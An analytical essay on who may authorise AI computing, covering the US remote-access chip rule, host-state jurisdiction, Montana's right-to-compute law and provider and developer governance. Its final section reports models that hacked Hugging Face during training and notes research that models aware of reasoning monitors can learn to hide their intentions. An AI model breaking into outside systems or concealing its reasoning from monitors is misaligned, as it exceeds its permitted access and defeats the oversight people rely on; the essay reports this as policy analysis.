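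A Chinese company also cannot avoid the rule by having someone else rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement extends to a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, a Norwegian data centre could fall under the rule if a French developer rented chips there to train a model for a Chinese bank.

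#### What a supplier has to know

A chip seller cannot protect itself under American export law by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in that law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects the seller to obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

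This turns private companies into inspectors. Nvidia or a server manufacturer has to learn about its customers' customers, who may not want to reveal their business to a supplier. The arrangement helps the United States, which has no right to send officials into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent but has leverage because the data centre needs more chips.

#### Chips that are already abroad

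Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of an American chip lawfully installed in a foreign data centre. A customer from a restricted country then rents the chip's computing power remotely. If this takes the centre above the threshold, BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chip has not moved, and whoever owns or operates the chip needs a licence. This applies even to an operator that took no part in the original import. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement.

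Data centres that provided restricted companies with a "significant" volume of compute before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer by the deadline.

The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement. BIS exempts ranking systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same security threat. However, someone has to know what the customer is running to apply the exemption.

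#### The five countries and the American exemption

Separately from the data-centre control, exporters now need a licence to send any advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its intended use. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will pass from these countries to prohibited users. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

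Amazon could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, while a Malaysian company building an identical one would need it. Amazon would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer there, because the data-centre control does not exempt American companies. Treating American and Malaysian builders differently has a security rationale, since American courts can punish an American parent company, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

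The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but officials presume they will approve it, and recipients on an approved list need none. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under American export law. The United States thus uses access to its chips and its market to press other governments to police their own data centres.

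### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP. The same limit equals 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five 72-chip B200 racks, and is less than half the yearly allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

At 16-bit precision, a cluster of 758 H100s has a listed speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in a real training run, the calculation for 90 days is:

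7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Amount of training | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of listed speed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold | About 13 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold | About 10½ years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4 | About 53 years |

Training in 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Even so, the licence requirement begins far below the scale of a frontier training run. Its hardware threshold is less than a hundredth of the computing speed at which President Biden's 2023 order required clusters to be reported.

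The threshold can still serve a purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, a widely used model released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A cluster of 758 such chips could supply that many hours in about five months. The cluster could also run or modify a finished model, and the November rule covers both training and running. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large run from many small rentals.

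The January rule makes the low threshold harder to explain. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the cap on H200 shipments to China is half the volume shipped to American customers, far more than 758 chips. Chinese companies can therefore apply to import H200s in bulk, while a data centre in Thailand needs a licence before it rents several hundred to them. Officials review both kinds of application case by case, so the two rules do not contradict each other. But the government cannot easily argue that 758 chips are dangerous in themselves, and the threshold makes more sense as the point at which officials want to learn who the customer is.

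### Does the statute allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. When a data centre rents out computing time, the customer receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), and reaffirmed this in 2014. Companies relied on this advice when they built international cloud businesses.

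Critics of the rule also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 statute to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). By early December it had not become law, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, from which WilmerHale infers that officials thought they needed a new statute. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

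The government answers that it is controlling chips, and that renting is one use of a chip. Export law has long restricted goods according to their end use, for instance when a buyer intends them for a weapons programme. The EAR already count a change of end use as an in-country transfer. BIS therefore calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

BIS also claims in the rule's preamble that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always applied if that entity bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute. The preamble says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The remote-user test depends on the customer's share, so it can apply below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, its access comes to about 9.5 million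 TPP, which is under that threshold, but its 60 per cent share would meet the older test as BIS now reads it.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". National Law Review objects that the interpretation makes the ban retroactive, and notes that BIS said in 2025 it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services to China. An operator that read the 2009 advice and the 2025 announcement had good reason to think renting was lawful.

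The government's legal position under the rule is strongest for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and the exporter knows the intended use. The position is less clear when a data centre later changes customers, since a court would have to accept that a new rental contract changes the end use of hardware that does the same kind of work as before. It is weakest for a data centre that served the same Chinese customer before and after 19 November, because the operator has exported nothing and changed nothing. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would break without a licence. That may explain why the stated consequence is the loss of future chips rather than a fine.

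No company appears to have challenged the rule in court by early December 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. The 2018 statute would also make a challenge harder, because it exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory powers or had violated the Constitution. The lawsuit over the June letter to Anthropic raises the related question of whether remote use of a model is an export. A foreign operator that needs Nvidia's next chips may in any case prefer to apply for a licence rather than sue the office that grants it.

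### How much the security argument justifies

Even if the statute allows the rule, the supplier state's moral case depends on the buyer's agreement to the terms. That case is strong for chips sold after 19 November with the required warning, but weak for chips sold earlier. A Malaysian operator that bought hardware in 2024 knew that American export law applied to it, and perhaps that the law could change, but official advice at the time was that renting out capacity was not an export. Buyers also have limited freedom to choose other chips, because the foreign direct product rule covers most of those that compete with Nvidia's.

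A company's headquarters is also an imprecise guide to danger. A data centre would need a licence to let a Chinese hospital group train a model to read X-rays above the threshold, but not to let a British company do riskier work on the same machines. Supporters can reply that officials can verify who owns a company but not what it will do with a trained model, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. These points justify a review, and a fair review would approve the hospital. BIS has not published the factors it will consider in such reviews.

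Some of the conditions protect American commerce more directly than security. The January limits on volume and factory capacity reserve chips for American customers, and BIS lists economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" as part of its mission. A supporter might answer that technological leadership is a matter of security, because the country with the best models will also have the best cyber weapons. On that view, though, almost any useful work by a Chinese company counts as a threat, and the supplier state's claim extends beyond dangerous uses.

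The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s in Virginia gets the same computation as it would in Malaysia. The government may be better able to watch the Virginia site, but the control omits it because export law is limited, not because the customer could train anything different there.

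The chips also depend on technology from other states. TSMC cannot make the most advanced ones without lithography machines from the Netherlands, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. If contributing essential technology gives a state the right to approve every later use, the Dutch and South Korean governments could each claim a veto over an American company's training run in Texas. American officials would hardly accept that, so they need to base their own claim on more than the origin of the technology, such as a threat to the United States in particular or a duty that falls on the state with the most power to prevent harm.

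## The case for the state where the data centre stands

The host state claims authority over a data centre because the building stands on its soil. The centre takes up land, draws on the local grid and depends on local courts to enforce its contracts. These burdens fall on the people who live nearby, and their government has to answer to them if the power fails. Supporters of the territorial claim conclude that the same government should decide what companies may do with the centre's computers. On this view, Malaysia needs no special reason to regulate a training run in Johor, just as it needs none for a chemical plant there.

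*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, offers a practical argument for letting states regulate the computing done on their territory. The United States can regulate many leading developers because they are American companies, and the European Union has a large market that developers want to sell in. Most countries have neither advantage. But if such a country has data centres, its officials can require the operators to keep records, check customers or cut off a developer that breaks the rules. A state that tries to regulate machines abroad may struggle to enforce its laws, and other states may contest them.

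The argument from local accountability is strongest for harms that stay local. Malaysians bear the strain that a data centre puts on their grid, but a dangerous model trained there could harm people in any country, and hardly any of them vote in Malaysia. The host might gain taxes and jobs from a training run whose risks fall mostly on foreigners. The argument also holds only if the host's government answers to its people, which is not true of every country building data centres.

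### Grounds of jurisdiction in international law

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules and enforce them. International law recognises several grounds for it, so more than one state can have a good claim over the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the main grounds apply to data centres. It treats jurisdiction based on effects as part of the territorial ground, though lawyers often list the two separately.

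| Ground | What it lets a state regulate | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct on its own soil | The host state, over everything in the data centre; the supplier state, over chips that leave its soil |
| Effects | Conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its soil | The supplier state, and any other state that a model might harm |
| Nationality | Conduct of its own citizens and companies anywhere | The user state, over the developer; the operator's home state, over the data centre |
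| Protection of security | Conduct abroad that threatens the state itself, such as forging its currency | The supplier state, over foreign companies' use of its technology |

No general rule ranks states' grounds for jurisdiction, but the host state has an advantage in enforcement. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may make laws about some conduct abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. American officials can write a rule for a data centre in Johor, but they would need Malaysia's permission to seize its servers.

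The American claim only partly fits these grounds. The United States can rely on territory when a chip leaves American soil, and on nationality when the exporter is an American company such as Nvidia. Neither ground easily covers a Malaysian company that rents out chips it already owns. The foreign direct product rule relies instead on the American technology in the chip, and other governments have long denied that technology has a nationality.

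That dispute reached its peak in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the United States did not gain jurisdiction over people because they held American goods or technology. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods despite the ban. The court found that nationality, the protection of security, and effects in the United States did not justify applying American law to Sensor. President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

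The security and effects grounds are stronger for AI chips than they were for a pipeline, at least if the customer is likely to build cyber weapons. They are much weaker for harmless commercial training, but the November 2026 rule has no general exception for it.

### Where the compute is and who controls it

Few countries have much compute to govern. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in October 2023. Only 39 countries had a region, and only 30 had one with the graphics chips that AI developers use. The researchers call countries whose chips suited training the "Compute North", countries whose older chips were better for running finished models the "Compute South", and countries with no AI chips in public clouds the "Compute Desert". China had 27 regions with AI chips and the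 United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions offering the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

A follow-up study in 2025 counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The follow-up covered nine cloud companies and the earlier study only six, so the increase from 30 countries to 33 may not mean that compute had spread.

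The follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), measures a country's control of compute in three ways: how much is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres and which country's companies supply the AI chips. If Microsoft installs Nvidia chips in its data centre near Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia has compute on its territory, but American companies own the centre and supply the chips.

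Richardson and colleagues used public reports to examine who operates data centres outside the United States, covering 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of projects by value, probably an underestimate because information about China is scarce. The sample has other large gaps. For example, no operator could be found for projects worth 36 per cent of the total.

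Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment is a fair guide to capacity, American companies operate nearly half of the remaining 46 per cent. The United States could then claim authority over about three-quarters of the world's capacity through territory and nationality, without relying on the technology in the chips. A purely territorial system would reduce its share to about half, which is probably still more than any other state's.

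These shares can change quickly. In the 2023 census, Malaysia had one cloud region with AI chips, and it offered only the V100, a model from 2017. Between 2021 and November 2026, the country attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

### How states use their authority at home

China uses its territorial authority to keep some foreign chips out. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That November, Reuters reported that government rules required new state-funded computing centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips.

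A Chinese company that wants to install an Nvidia chip may need approval in both Washington and Beijing. China can refuse some foreign chips because Huawei and other Chinese companies make alternatives, though less powerful ones. Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips abroad. Renting is now less certain, and Nvidia has said it is "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

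Europe already has many data centres, and its governments worry about who owns them. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. According to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that it would keep data stored in France from American authorities.

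The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In October 2025 the Commission also published criteria for scoring the sovereignty of the cloud services it buys, including their exposure to foreign law. The plan would put more compute on European territory and the criteria favour European owners, but neither would reduce Europe's dependence on American chips. Tech Policy Press describes how foreign suppliers respond to such worries by selling "sovereignty as a service". Nvidia, for example, promotes national AI data centres in countries from Denmark to Thailand.

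A host can also agree to give up some of its authority. In a data embassy, the host lets a foreign state's law govern a data centre, or part of one, on its territory. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of essential government databases there so that the state could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent.

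Saudi Arabia proposed extending this idea to commercial computing in a draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. One kind of hub would serve only a foreign government. In the others, companies could run data centres or store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state. Under both the Luxembourg agreement and the Saudi draft, the host state consents to foreign law before it applies. Malaysia and Singapore did not consent to the November 2026 rule, which took effect within days of its announcement.

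### China's response to the November 2026 rule

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American law that reaches abroad. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he complained that it harmed Chinese companies and interfered in China's trade with other countries. These are mainly a user state's complaints, and he did not argue that the rule took decisions away from Malaysia or Singapore.

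The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and it has new legal tools to impose them. In April 2026 China published regulations against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully applied outside their own territory. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) lists the tools as injunctions against obeying such laws, a "malicious entity list" and a right for injured parties to sue. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the regulations also allow retaliation against foreign companies that carry out the foreign measures. Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm, notes that the commerce ministry issued its first formal order blocking American measures on 2 May, under older rules. If China used these powers against the chip rule, a Malaysian data centre that dropped a Chinese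 customer to satisfy the United States could face penalties in China.

China's own laws weaken its objection in principle. According to RegFollower, the April regulations let China claim jurisdiction over activities abroad that have an "appropriate connection" to it. Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* reports that the United States warned American companies on 30 November about six recent Chinese decrees that govern business conduct at home and abroad. Both governments make laws for conduct abroad and object when the other does.

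China has apparently not yet retaliated. On 24 November it extended its suspension of controls on exports of gallium and some other critical minerals to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On 30 November it imposed export controls on certain robots, but it cited national security and did not present them as a response to the chip rule. The next day its commerce ministry condemned the rule again.

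China has a lot to lose if the United States enforces the rule strictly. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule would probably delay the training of its next models.

### The answers of Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the American rule. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once the United States had explained them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." He noted that Malaysia does not make the chips. He thus treated the rule as a condition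 of buying them, and companies could avoid it by buying something else.

A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." Malaysia also pledged to tell data centres not to provide space or services to companies that the United States had blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But the trade ministry was still waiting for the United States to clarify the rule and had not issued an official notice about it. A minister had therefore publicly told Malaysian companies to follow American law, but apparently no new Malaysian law required them to.

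Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that in July 2025 Malaysia introduced permits for moving American AI chips out of or through the country and said it would "not tolerate the misuse of its jurisdiction". An investment bank quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* hoped the permits would "placate the US".

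Within hours of the rule's publication, two Singaporean ministries said they were discussing with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said the talks were meant to share information and find "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". If that mechanism let American officials inspect companies in Singapore, Singapore would be granting the permission that the *Lotus* judgment requires.

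In return, Singapore can offer American investigators the local help they need to find out where chips have gone. But its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's own investigation of suspicious server purchases despite repeated requests, Garekar reports. By 1 December the tone was warmer, with Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, saying he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation and wanted the country to set the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*.

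Both governments were under commercial pressure. In late November, several news organisations reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Singapore's deputy prime minister could not confirm this, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the rule could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by up to 0.19 percentage points. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that a Thai vice minister said Thailand was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely.

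### What compliance shows about sovereignty

A host state can obey another state's rule because it agrees with the aim, or because refusing would do it too much harm. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished outside influence that a government invites from influence that others impose on it. He also used the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a government's ability to control what crosses its borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies the term to flows of data. Malaysia can control which chips leave the country, since it can refuse a permit, but it has little control over whether new ones arrive.

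Some evidence suggests that host governments agree with the United States. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all say they do not want to become channels for illegal chip trade, and Singapore has investigated suspect companies under its own law. But the American rule aims at more than preventing smuggling. Renting computing power to Chinese companies was lawful and profitable in these countries, and their governments did not stop it until the United States acted.

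Malaysia's plans also suggest that it is adapting to American priorities. It intends to make data centres declare only the AI chips that are under American export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. A government that wanted to know what companies were doing with compute in its territory would also ask about chips from Huawei, so the planned declaration is better suited to helping the United States enforce its rule.

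Compliance therefore shows that the United States has de facto authority over these data centres, but not that this authority is legitimate. Malaysia still has the legal power to tax a data centre, cut its electricity or close it. But companies cannot safely rely on Malaysia's permission, because an operator that served a large Chinese customer without an American licence could lose its supply of new chips. China is less exposed to this threat because it has its own chipmakers. A host country that wants to make its own decisions about compute may benefit more from a second chip supplier than from a stronger legal claim.

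The American reply is that governments need to know more than a chip's location. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Helberg said, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. The other half is who can use it "from the other side of the world". A host government may not know who the users are, which makes it hard to claim that it has decided who may use its country's compute. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, had no details of its data centres' Chinese customers when the rule took effect, because operators had never had to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

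This reply justifies requiring data centres to identify their customers, which Malaysia could do under its own law. It is a weaker argument for an American veto over customers the host has identified and accepted. To justify such a veto, the United States has to show that the particular use threatens it, or that the host cannot be trusted to judge the risk.

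## The case for owners, cloud companies and developers

Supporters of the claims of companies that own, rent out or use compute defend two positions. One is that nobody needs permission to compute, so a government has to justify each restriction. The other is that somebody should refuse dangerous uses, but that this job should go to the companies that run the machines and train the models, because they know most about them and can act fastest.

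### A right to compute

Those who think computing should need no permission see it as an ordinary activity that people do with their own property, often to express something. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, describes lawful access to computing as an extension of rights people already have, which the government should protect.

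Montana wrote this view into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts people's ability to own or lawfully use computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. The state would have to show that it was protecting the public from something very serious and that no lighter measure would work.

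The act defines computational resources to include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that processes information. Its definition of government action includes permits and tests, so a Montana licence for training runs would have to meet the standard. The act lists four compelling interests, though it allows for others:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk management policy
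- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances that data centres cause, which could include noise

Catastrophic harm from a powerful model is not on the list, but the preamble acknowledges that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public safety. A court would probably accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Montana would find it harder to prove that it needed to require a licence rather than reports or audits.

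The act leaves large gaps in developers' protection. It binds only state and local government in Montana, so a federal licensing system would still apply there in full. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can repeal or override. An earlier version would have required operators to be able to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The enacted version requires only the risk management policy, which an operator may write after putting the system into use. The Mackinac Center's account wrongly includes the shutdown duty.

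Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces the act to a 2023 Montana "right to mine" law, which protected cryptocurrency mining. No other state appears to have enacted a similar right-to-compute law. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March 2026 after a committee backed it 15 to 0, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). That bill also relied on the state constitution's right to privacy. Bills in Ohio and South Carolina were still in committee in early 2026.

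Critics suspect that large companies would benefit most. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills would make AI harder for states and cities to regulate just as those companies rush to build data centres. Testimony against Ohio's bill concerned the centres' use of water. Montana's exception for nuisances partly addresses this complaint, but a town that refused a data centre for other reasons might have to defend its decision under the act.

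The link between computing and free speech has some support in federal law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. This reasoning gives more protection to a researcher who publishes a training method than to a company that runs the method on 100,000 chips, because the run does much more than communicate an idea.

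### Why AI chips are unlike uranium

Supporters of strict compute controls often point to uranium as a precedent, because governments already monitor its supply and enrichment. Opponents reply that uranium has only two important bulk uses, weapons and power stations. Inspectors can therefore monitor the fuel without monitoring the millions of people who use the electricity. Enrichment levels also give inspectors a physical sign of what the fuel is for. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons normally need about 90 per cent.

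AI chips have many legitimate uses, and no physical property of the computation distinguishes them from dangerous ones. The same kinds of operation can train a model to forecast floods or to break into computer networks. No known technical method can identify only the dangerous work without compromising other users' privacy. To be certain, an authority would have to inspect what hospitals, banks and newspapers were doing with their computers. It would also gain great power over the economy, which a government with authoritarian aims could use to entrench itself. Opponents of such controls argue that this danger may be as serious as the one the controls are meant to prevent, though some accept export controls and customer checks.

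The argument is strong against controls on small amounts of compute but much weaker against controls on the largest amounts. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP is unlikely ever to affect a hospital, whereas ControlAI's much lower threshold for clusters might. But as algorithms improve, an authority would have to keep lowering its threshold to control the same AI ability. Each reduction would affect more harmless users, which would strengthen the case against control even though the ability was no less dangerous.

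### What a compute provider can see and do

A right to compute like Montana's restrains governments but does not stop a cloud company from refusing a customer. Supporters of private authority see this freedom to refuse as an advantage, because the company already has the customer records, the engineers and the means to disconnect a machine.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, identify four roles that a compute provider can play.

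| Role | What the provider does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects data centres, networks and customers' models against theft and attack | Fails if the customer neglects its own security |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much compute and when | Shows little about what a model can do |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is, what type of work it is running and how much compute the work uses | Cannot check training data or safety tests without seeing code and data |
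| Enforcing | Limits or ends a customer's access, or disables a system | The customer may find another provider |

Providers already do some of this for commercial reasons. They guard their buildings because customers demand it, and they record usage so they can bill for it. Airlines and banks do similar work for governments when they check identities, keep records and turn some customers away.

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably work out the type and size of a job without reading its content. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, exchanging data at regular intervals. Inference tends to rise and fall with user demand. The provider can see these patterns in measurements of processor activity and network traffic.

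The provider can also estimate the size of the job. If a customer uses 10,000 H100s for 50 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, the calculation is:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 4.32 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That exceeds the European Union's threshold but not California's. The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but the 40 per cent figure requires measurements on the machines. Without those measurements, the bill is still enough to calculate an upper limit. At full speed with 8-bit numbers, the same chips would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the customer cannot have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ on them alone. But the customer could have done the rest of the work with another provider, and neither provider would see the total.

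A customer might also disguise a training run as something else, and Heim and colleagues list resisting such evasion as an unsolved problem. Providers cannot yet confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

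Heim and colleagues propose these roles as a way to enforce public rules, with the provider acting as an intermediary between the developer and the regulator. The case for private authority would also let the provider set the rules. The provider's technical knowledge is not enough to justify this, because being able to tell that a customer is training a large model gives it no special insight into how much risk the public should accept.

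The scheme also assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so nobody outside either company can cut off its computing power. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, but someone outside the company would then have to check that it complied.

### When a provider withdraws service

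In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms of service against part of a state. The terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's review found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

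Smith said the review relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's content. The case therefore supports the claim that a provider can enforce a rule without reading what its customers store. No court had to approve the decision, and the Israeli government could not prevent it.

The Microsoft case gives less support to the claim that providers know most about how customers use their machines. In May 2025 Microsoft said that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Journalists then supplied the information that led it to act, and it withdrew service seven weeks after their report. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon. A provider can stop a customer from using the provider's machines, but this may only delay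 the customer if other companies are willing to serve it.

People who welcomed Microsoft's decision may still object to the company having the power to make it. An American company decided what a foreign military could do with data in Europe. It could have used the same power to protect a surveillance programme by disconnecting the journalists who exposed it. Developers claim similar powers over their models, and Anthropic's limits on military use led to a dispute with the United States Department of War.

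### How developers authorise their own runs

Leading developers have written policies for deciding whether to continue work on a dangerous model. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each describes abilities that would cause concern, such as hacking, and the safeguards the company plans to have in place if a model acquires them. The company tests the model, interprets the results and decides whether to continue, and it can also rewrite the policy.

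In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while less careful ones continue. That may be true, but the change makes the company's caution depend on its rivals' progress, and outsiders had no part in that decision.

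OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in the following months. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, it halted research in which models could run code or reach the internet. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), staff reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller tests. One reason was early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later said it had started the large run on 28 August.

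The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that OpenAI was also building a system to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model. The system would need 20 per cent more computing power. An outside regulator could hardly have designed it so quickly, which supports the argument from speed. However, the system examines a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's own research in 2025 showed that a model that knows about such monitoring can learn to hide its intentions. Owners may therefore still know too little about their models, even though they know more than officials do.

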